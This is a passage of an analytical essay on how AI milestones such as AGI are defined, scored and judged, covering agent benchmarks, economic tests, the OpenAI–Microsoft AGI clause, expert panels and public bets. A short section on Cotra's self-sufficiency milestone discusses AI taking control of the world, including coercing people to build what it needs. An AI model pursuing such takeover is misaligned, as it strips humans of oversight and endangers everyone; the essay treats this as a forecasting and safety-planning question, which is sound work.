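Finally, partial credit can produce a false pass. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts, checking bank and email records, and reacting to a new message that arrives halfway through.

Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints, which produce a score between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas for the two ways of adding up the scores s₁ to s_N on N tasks:

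partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. If a milestone required AI to "do half of ordinary computer work", a company could use the partial score to report that its model had passed, even though the model left almost four in five tasks unfinished or wrong.

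Binary scoring is the right choice for a milestone about replacing human work, and *OSWorld 2.0* uses it as its main measure. If an expense claim passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints but has the wrong amount, partial credit gives it 96%, and someone still has to find the mistake. Partial credit is useful to researchers who want to know where agents go wrong, because a binary score gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that misses only the final check. *OSWorld 2.0* introduced checkpoints for this reason.

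The choice between binary and partial scoring can reverse a ranking. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial for its largest model in August, so that model beats Claude Opus 4.8 on finished tasks but loses to it on partial credit. The margins are too small to show which agent is better.

Claude Opus 4.8 could carry out individual steps but couldn't reliably finish long tasks. It scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. On the longest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, agents still earned high partial scores but finished almost none, because they lost track of instructions, missed new information and didn't check their work.

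## Do economic effects make better milestones than abilities?

An AI that earns partial marks on tasks but can't finish them won't change an economy much, so definitions of transformative AI depend on AI's effects on society rather than its test scores. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that greatly sped up a few sciences could meet this definition even if it lacked many human abilities.

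Karnofsky acknowledged that this leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. AI meets it in any of three ways:

- It can do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a change.
- It can do, without help and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of its wages.
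- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons becomes the main driver itself.

The condition about jobs and wages describes an ability that AI could have even if no employer used it. Tying the condition to the tasks of 2016 avoids a problem with using current wages, which fall for any work that AI takes over.

Later definitions set numerical thresholds for the economic effect. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, requires AI to replace people in at least 50% of economically useful work. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann uses economic growth as an indicator. According to *Economic Turing Test*, a set of notes on his views, transformative AI implies that world output grows by more than about 10% a year, compared with about 3% now. At 10%, the world economy would double in about 7 years instead of 23.

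The Industrial Revolution would not have met a 10% threshold, since annual growth averaged less than 3%. That growth changed the world because it continued for decades, when economies had barely grown before. A threshold set as a multiple of the previous growth rate, sustained for many years, would fit Karnofsky's comparison better, but nobody could confirm that it had been met until those years had passed.

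In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that people use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three grades of transformative change, all of which no motivated group could practically reverse.

| Grade | Change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly affects one field, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
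| Transformative | Affects most important aspects of life, probably with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Radically changes measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

However, AI qualifies for a grade if it has the "potential" to cause the change. An observer can therefore apply the grades before the change happens, but only by judging what the AI could do, which brings back the difficulties of measuring ability.

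### What effects prove, and when

AI is much less likely to falsely pass an economic milestone, such as doubling the world's output, than a test of its abilities. A company can raise a model's test score by training it on leaked questions, but to have a large economic effect, AI has to do work that many customers will pay for, including the parts that nobody thought to put in a test.

Economic evidence arrives late, though. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calls adoption and growth figures lagging indicators, because electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that such technologies often raise productivity only after people have improved them and developed complementary inventions. They also warn that radical change might come without smaller changes first, so the lower grades may not give advance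 warning of the highest.

AI's economic effects also depend on whether employers use it and lawmakers allow it. If one country lets AI prescribe medicine and another forbids it, the same model could transform health care in the first and have little effect in the second. Under a definition based on effects, the model would wrongly fail the test in the second country, even though it is just as capable there.

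People may disagree about what caused an economic effect even after it occurs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that historians still dispute how much of the Industrial Revolution to credit to the steam engine. The same problem arises with online freelance work. *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that entry-level projects on the platform Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while all projects fell by 19.1%. AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of the entry-level decline if it caused only the difference between these figures, and for all 29 if it caused the whole decline. The counts don't show which is true, because a weak economy or a rival platform could also reduce the number of projects.

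AI creates work in this market too. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, though average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. To measure how much human work AI has replaced, researchers have to subtract the new work from the lost work, but much of the new work may have replaced other projects.

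### Revenue and adoption

Revenue figures appear much sooner than growth statistics. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) cites unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion.

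If the last figure is right, revenue has grown more than tenfold in about two years. This is good evidence that customers find the products useful, or expect to, but not that the products have general ability, because a narrow product can also earn billions. Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that Google's search engine has long surpassed any person at recalling facts without anyone calling it AGI. The search engine has also been very profitable, so a profit test such as the $100 billion one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on could have counted it as AGI.

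Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Patwardhan and colleagues studied 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. OpenAI's reported revenue of $70 billion is 2.3% of that. But if AI did the work at a tenth of the human price, $70 billion would pay for work that used to cost $700 billion. As AI gets cheaper, revenue could even fall while AI does more work.

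Adoption figures show how widely AI has spread. The share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But a firm where one person drafts emails with AI counts the same as a firm where AI does most of the accounting. Adoption can also rise without the models improving, because people are still learning to use the ones they have.

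### The economic Turing test

An examiner can avoid some of the delay by giving AI paid work and checking whether the result is good enough, without waiting for employers to adopt it. Mann's "economic Turing test" does this with whole jobs. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI does a job without revealing what it is and passes if the employer decides to hire it. By this definition, transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass the test for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay. *Economic Turing Test* likens the list of jobs to the basket of goods economists use to compare prices between countries. Lenny's Newsletter, which published an interview with Mann, gives 2027 or 2028 as his likely date.

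Weighting by pay makes the test easier for an AI without a body. Suppose 40% of people work at desks and earn on average 1.6 times as much as everyone else. Their share of all pay is

(40 × 1.6) / (40 × 1.6 + 60) ≈ 52%.

AI could then reach the threshold by passing for desk jobs alone, although 60% of workers do something else.

An employer is a better judge than a stranger making small talk, but can still be wrong about a new employee. An accountant's mistakes may not appear until an audit, so an AI that made such mistakes could pass a short trial. The rule as described also sets no limit on cost, unlike Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages. An AI that cost ten times as much as the person it replaced could pass every trial and have very little effect on the economy.

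### Two tests with very different scores

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on pieces of paid work instead of whole jobs. In both, people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the main score is the share of tasks on which the AI does at least as well. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For a smaller set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess the source because Grok's work occasionally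 included its name.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The researchers hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, each with the client's instructions, the input files and the finished product. They kept 240 of the 550 projects. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether "a reasonable client" would accept each AI result as at least equal to the freelancer's.

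| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, design, video, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score when the test was introduced in autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score in July 2026 | No newer score | 15.8% |

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to its longer projects and to AI's weakness with images, sound and video. Later results suggest that the kind of work matters more than its length. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models succeed at least as often on projects that took freelancers longer. AI still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but it finishes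 some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

In the first tests of the Remote Labor Index, models also had only an hour and little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham report that the evaluators had fixed much of this before the best score reached 4%, so these limits can't explain most of the gap with GDPval.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects), ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an initial figure of 16.1%. Better models don't account for all of the rise from 2.5% in under a year. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours per project, provides over 30 professional applications and has a second agent criticise the first one's work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models,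 because it costs more to run.

Weighting projects by pay, as Mann proposes, would have lowered the Remote Labor Index's first result. Manus, the best agent when the index was introduced, completed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

The choice of judge matters even more. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

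Human judges are also less reliable than they first appear. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues checked the AI results that evaluators had accepted, which reduces the risk of false passes. On GDPval, where results are closer, experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

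Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval supplies all the necessary information at the start, while an employee often has to find out what the task is. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out tutoring and project management, which involve other people, so an AI could get full marks and still be unable to do that work. It also leaves out back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, and AI may be better at that than at most of the work the index includes. Brand and Burnham expect that high scores would lead professionals to spend more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do, but would not show that AI could replace them.

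Newer models have done fairly well on a similar test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest listed pass rate on its 122 professional tasks, at 45.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. If a definition said only "half of professional work", AI would have met it by February 2026 on GDPval, narrowly missed it on Snorkel AI's test and fallen far short on the Remote Labor Index.

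### The argument that AGI isn't a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing from the gap between abilities and effects that AGI isn't a milestone at all. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it soon affected the course of a war. They think AGI will be neither observable nor immediately important.

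When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, OpenAI had released o3, a model that had learned to search the web and use tools while reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, and Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called it a "jagged AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor don't find these views crazy. They imagine a much more competent system with the same design, which could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. Such a system might meet several definitions of AGI and still be unable to learn a new skill from experience. If informed people can disagree about whether AGI is already here, its arrival isn't unmistakable in the way an explosion is.

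Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because companies have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to change laws. They expect people to move during that time to tasks that AI hasn't taken over. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would keep its lead, because the knowledge spreads quickly. They conclude that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects but define it by a system's properties, and whether those properties produce the effects depends on everything around the system. On this view, anyone who defines AGI by its transformation of the economy can identify it only in hindsight.

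The evidence for the first half of this argument is strong, since the same model can pass or fail depending on the test, the harness and the judge. The second half is less certain. Adoption may take decades in hospitals and law firms, but AI companies adopt their own products almost immediately, and Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. If AI has its first large effect on AI research, the delay could be short in the industry that determines how fast AI improves.

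Security planning is the best reason to keep some milestones based on ability, because a safeguard has to be in place before the harm it prevents. Suppose a company needs one year to protect a model from theft by a foreign government, and the model's abilities show up in economic statistics two years after it gains them. If the company waits for the statistics, it will finish the safeguard three years late. Some harms also don't depend on wide adoption, since one group could use a model to develop a weapon before most businesses had started using it.

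The thresholds in companies' safety policies already concern particular abilities, so this reply doesn't require a milestone called AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept those thresholds and still deny that general intelligence has its own threshold.

### Could AI survive without people?

Ajeya Cotra also tries to avoid the term AGI, but she wants a clearer milestone to replace it. In January 2026, she disagreed with the policy analyst Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She argued that the model couldn't do some useful things that people can, such as run a vending machine at a profit. She didn't think a better harness would fix this, because AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she didn't consider whether the model was AGI the most interesting disagreement, because the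 term is so vague that people can easily weaken its definition.

Cotra's preferred milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power plants, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to repair the electricity grid, mine quartz, manufacture chips and eventually invent new technology when materials ran out. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

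It is hard to imagine an AI appearing to meet this milestone without really meeting it, because gaming a benchmark would not keep a power station running. The milestone also makes disagreements obvious. Cotra expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast absurd.

Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on adoption as well as ability. If AI could run every chip factory but people still ran them, it wouldn't be self-sufficient. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate within a couple of years of being able to. Anyone who expects regulation or physical bottlenecks to delay them longer has an important disagreement with her about how soon adoption will follow ability.

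Nobody can test the milestone directly. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and it is unclear whether AI could manage without them. Examiners could test parts of the milestone, for instance by having AI run a data centre and its power supply for a year and counting how often a person has to step in. A year without help would be strong evidence that AI can handle maintenance, but not that it can handle mining or chip-making.

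Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But she doesn't want safety measures to wait until AI is obviously self-sufficient, because it might take control while still relying on people for physical work, or force some of them to build what it needs.

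## Who decides that a milestone has been reached?

If nobody can test a milestone directly, someone has to judge whether AI has reached it, and the judge may have a large financial stake in the answer. The best-documented case is a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the AGI clause in their contract through the companies' later announcements. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable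 work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026).

This is almost identical to the sentence in OpenAI's charter, including the vague words "most" and "humans". The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that if laws or ethical concerns keep AI out of a job, nobody can see whether it outperforms people at it.

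In 2023 the companies reportedly kept their older definition of AGI and added a financial test, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Under that year's agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder reports that the systems didn't have to earn the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for showing that they could.

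Deciding whether a system can earn $100 billion requires a forecast, even though a sum of money looks easier to check than "most economically valuable work". Whoever makes the forecast has to assume prices, customers, computing costs and what competitors will do. If a rival released an equally good model, OpenAI's expected profits could fall below the threshold even though its own model hadn't changed. The reported wording also doesn't say over what period the money must be earned, so a product that earned $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years.

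The test makes more sense as protection for investors. Microsoft's share of the maximum was $92 billion at the time. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) found the same figure in Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, as the target return on investments of about $13 billion. Under the test, OpenAI couldn't end Microsoft's rights until the technology was good enough to repay Microsoft about seven times its investment.

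### Two companies that wanted opposite verdicts

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in conflict over the clause. The Sun reported that Microsoft wanted to remove it and OpenAI refused. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that the benchmark could be reached at all.

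OpenAI executives reportedly discussed basing a declaration on a coding agent that could outdo an advanced human programmer. This would have been a false pass under the contract's original definition, because programming is one occupation and "most economically valuable work" covers many. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but Windows Central notes that the case might have taken a very long time.

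Each company believed what was in its financial interest, though both may have been sincere. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If a declaration ended those payments, OpenAI would keep an extra $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue, and Microsoft would lose the same amount.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft wanted its rights to last beyond 2030. In October 2025 they reached a deal under which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). They changed the terms again in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

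| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

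The October terms had already made a declaration of AGI matter less, because Microsoft would have kept its licence afterwards. A verified declaration would still have ended the payments, the exclusivity and, if it came before the end of 2030, the access to research methods.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so it could stop a premature claim but couldn't do anything if OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet. That was a reasonable design for a contract in which OpenAI stood to gain from declaring. Fortune (2025) called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would treat one high-performing model as reaching the milestone.

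But the companies announced the panel without naming its members or its criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* complained. Altman and Nadella had no shared definition of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. If the panel had no agreed test, its members would have had to decide what AGI means as well as whether OpenAI had built it, so whoever picked the members would in effect have picked the definition.

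One part of the October agreement avoided this problem by relying on computing power, which an auditor can measure without judging intelligence. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to thresholds for computing power.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). In April they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, so this is an interpretation, though for the payments it is hard to think of another.

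GeekWire cites a report that the payments are capped at $38 billion. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. For the payments, at least, a date and a sum of money had replaced a condition that the companies would probably have fought over in court.

### Which way a judge leans

Any developer that judges its own milestones has an incentive to favor certain answers, though the incentives in the contract are unusually visible. Announcing a new capability attracts customers, investors and staff, while announcing that a model has crossed a safety threshold brings delays, extra security costs and possibly the attention of regulators. The same company can therefore be too quick to claim that a model has a new capability and too slow to acknowledge that it has crossed a safety threshold.

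In August and September 2026, Anthropic reported a steep rise on its self-rated index of research automation and an AI-driven speed-up just below the level its safety policy calls dramatic. Both reports may be accurate, but a company competing for customers would want to show a steep rise while staying below that level.

A developer has even more freedom if it can write the definition after seeing the system. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plan to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they plan to "define what that means" when they get there. They would probably then choose a definition that their system meets.

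An interested judge can still provide evidence, if observers allow for the direction of the interest. Suppose again that a milestone is 10% likely to have arrived. One judge gains from a yes and gives the benefit of every doubt. The other loses from a yes and admits it only when the case is overwhelming. With illustrative rates for how often each says yes, Bayes' rule gives:

| Judge | Says yes if the ability is there | Says yes if it isn't | Probability of the ability after a yes | After a no |
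|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from a yes | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Loses from a yes | 60% | 2% | 77% | 4% |

On these numbers a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have been weak evidence, while the same declaration by Microsoft would have been strong.

For safety thresholds, the judge is normally the company itself, which loses if the answer is yes, so its admissions deserve more belief than its denials. The source of a denial matters more when the ability was already plausible. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, a denial from the company lowers that only to 29%, while a denial from a judge who would gain from a yes lowers it to 9%. An outside evaluator is therefore most useful when a company reports that its model is still below a threshold.

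### Panels, councils and polls

Handing the decision to someone else removes the developer's bias but usually loses some of the developer's information.

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has the system, the records and the failed attempts | Gains or loses by the verdict |
| A panel set up by contract | Can see confidential evidence | The parties choose its members and its terms |
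| Staff of a forecasting website | No direct stake in the AI company | Mostly limited to public evidence and bound by the question's wording |
| A standing resolution council | Can settle questions that no published figure answers | Forecasters have to predict the council's opinion |
| An open poll | Cheap and quick | Voters may know little, or have bets on the result |
| A majority of surveyed experts | Extreme individual standards don't decide the result | The result depends on who is on the panel |

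Staff who settle questions by written rules can be impartial and still give an unhelpful verdict. If the rules require a contest that no longer takes place, as one of Metaculus's criteria for AGI nearly does, staff can't waive the requirement just because everyone agrees that AI would win. On Manifold, another forecasting site, the person who wrote a question usually settles it. That person can use common sense, but forecasters have to trust the judgment of someone they don't know.

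*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, proposes a resolution council for questions that no data source can settle. Its members would investigate and give their best judgement. One suitable question is how much labour machines will have automated by a given year, which the list defines as how many fewer human hours would be needed that year to produce the same output as all the work people did in 2023.

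The definition is clear but takes some thought to apply. By the list's rough estimate, secretarial work has been about 95% automated since 1960, mainly because people now type their own emails instead of dictating letters. An ordering screen at McDonald's counts as automating a waiter's work, even though the service is less personal. No statistics office publishes how much of a job has been automated, and according to the list, finding the answer might take a small research project.

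A council can't help with every question. For a question about how much extinction risk came from a particular training run, the list acknowledges that the council might know no more than the forecasters, which would defeat the purpose. Councils suit questions whose answers become clearer over time. Whether AGI has been reached is only partly such a question. People will learn more about what each system can do, but that evidence won't settle a disagreement between council members about whether physical work counts.

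Polls are simpler and suit questions about opinion, but voters who have bet on a question can vote for the side they bet on. Whoever runs a small poll can also shift the result afterwards, as Anthropic may have done with the one-sided follow-up to its staff survey.

### When most of the experts agree

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when most of the experts on its panel agree that it exists. AGI here means AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

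The definition is demanding, since an AI that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only matched the average translator would fall short. Experts have some room for judgement, though. If the only exception were a tiny occupation that nobody had tested, most experts would presumably ignore it, but someone applying the definition literally would have to say the milestone had not been reached.

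Suppose four of five experts would first accept in 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2070 that AGI exists, and the fifth never would. Under the majority rule, the milestone is reached in 2050, when the third expert accepts. The most easily impressed expert can't bring the date forward alone, and the one who will never agree can't block it. But if the organisers add two more people who will never agree, four of the seven have to accept, and the date moves to 2070 even though the AI is the same.

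In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

The 2050 date is conditional, so it is not the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not. A forecaster who held both median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would reach 50% some time later. This calculation is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.

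The experts are also forecasting their own panel's future opinion. If they share a mistaken idea of what accountants do, a large majority could agree that AI has mastered accounting when it hasn't. Many will also have made public predictions, and someone who has spent years arguing that AGI is decades away has a reason to set a high standard for it.

### The Olympiad gold medal

Even when a contest has numerical marks, people can disagree about who should judge it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school pupils six problems over two days, each worth seven points. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, recorded their probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%, so a gold would favour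 Yudkowsky by at least two to one.

The terms nearly caused trouble in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three problems. If the systems had scored one more point, the two men would have had to decide whether a gold-level score earned this way counted.

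In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad under the contest's time limits. Three former medallists had graded its proofs and given it 35 points, the minimum for gold. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded that model's proofs.

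Thang Luong, who led the work at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' internal marking guidelines. His objection was reasonable, since losing a single mark would have turned OpenAI's gold into a silver. The organisers confirmed Google DeepMind's marks but said they couldn't check how much computing power had gone into the results or whether people had helped.

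The verdict depends on how a bet was worded:

- If it required proofs good enough for gold, OpenAI's announcement was enough for anyone who trusted its graders.
- If it required official marks, only Google DeepMind's result counted.
- If it required an open-source system released before the contest, as the rules of a project called the IMO Grand Challenge did, both companies failed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had referred to the Grand Challenge's conditions without saying which ones mattered. A strict reader could therefore say that the 2025 result did not reach the milestone. That would be a mistake, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how good AI would become at mathematics, not about who could download it.

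### Kurzweil against Kapor

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, drafted their bet with much more care. In 2002 they bet $20,000, to go to charity, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with Kurzweil betting that it would. They published detailed rules on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation.

Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of conversation, compared with the five minutes per game in which GPT-4.5 persuaded most judges that it was human. The computer has to pass in two ways:

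1. At least two of the three judges have to decide that it is human.
2. The judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

The ranking guards against generous judges. If they call everyone human, the computer passes the first part, but it must still seem as human as most of its competitors. People with machine-enhanced brains may not take part as humans. A three-member committee runs the test. Each bettor or his representative has one seat, and the foundation chooses the third member, so neither bettor can decide the matter alone.

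The test's weakness is that it has only three judges. If a computer has an independent 30% chance of fooling each judge, it has about a 22% chance of fooling at least two of them. The ranking lowers the risk of a lucky pass, but nine judges would lower it further. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed only on how to test whether a computer can pass as a person in a long conversation, so neither could fairly complain if a very capable AI failed because it sounded too polished.

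### Auditing the people behind a definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint of June 2026, offers a more general framework, called DAF-AGI, for examining both a definition and its judge. One half grades a definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. The other half is an audit that covers who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it.

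The preprint applies the method to the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It groups definitions by what counts as the achievement.

| Family of definitions | What it counts | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on tasks | Yes |
| Economic | Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
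| Capability levels | Position in a scheme of abilities | No |
| Psychometric | A profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | How efficiently a system learns new tasks | No |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects a yes-or-no verdict | No verdict |

So the claim passes under only one family, which reflects its focus on performance on tasks. A claim that AI learns new games as quickly as people would do best under a different family. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 sources, and newer models might change the verdict on skill acquisition in particular, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

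J. E. Aguilera Briones, the preprint's only author, chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration. Nobody has validated the method, as the preprint acknowledges, and a second scorer might reach different grades. The audit's questions are useful even without the scores. For the October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, the answers are that the definition came from OpenAI's charter, both companies had money at stake, OpenAI would declare that the milestone had been reached, a panel with no published criteria would check that declaration, and the two companies could rewrite the terms, which they did six months later.

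### "Super Intelligence"

A government can also change the label it uses for AI without anyone judging whether a milestone has been reached. In September 2026, Euronews' *'Only high I.Q. individuals need apply'* (2026) reported that President Trump planned an "AI Force" overseen by an AI "czar". By 4 October, when Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead it, the name was "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). In between, Trump and six technology executives had signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) and other coverage describe commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, and none of them tests what an AI can do.

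The new names apply "superintelligence", forecasters' word for AI far more capable than the best people, to technology that companies already sell. The US side calls its planned talks with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A bet that the US government would refer to existing AI as superintelligence might now be won without any system having improved.

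## How can a definition be written that is hard to game?

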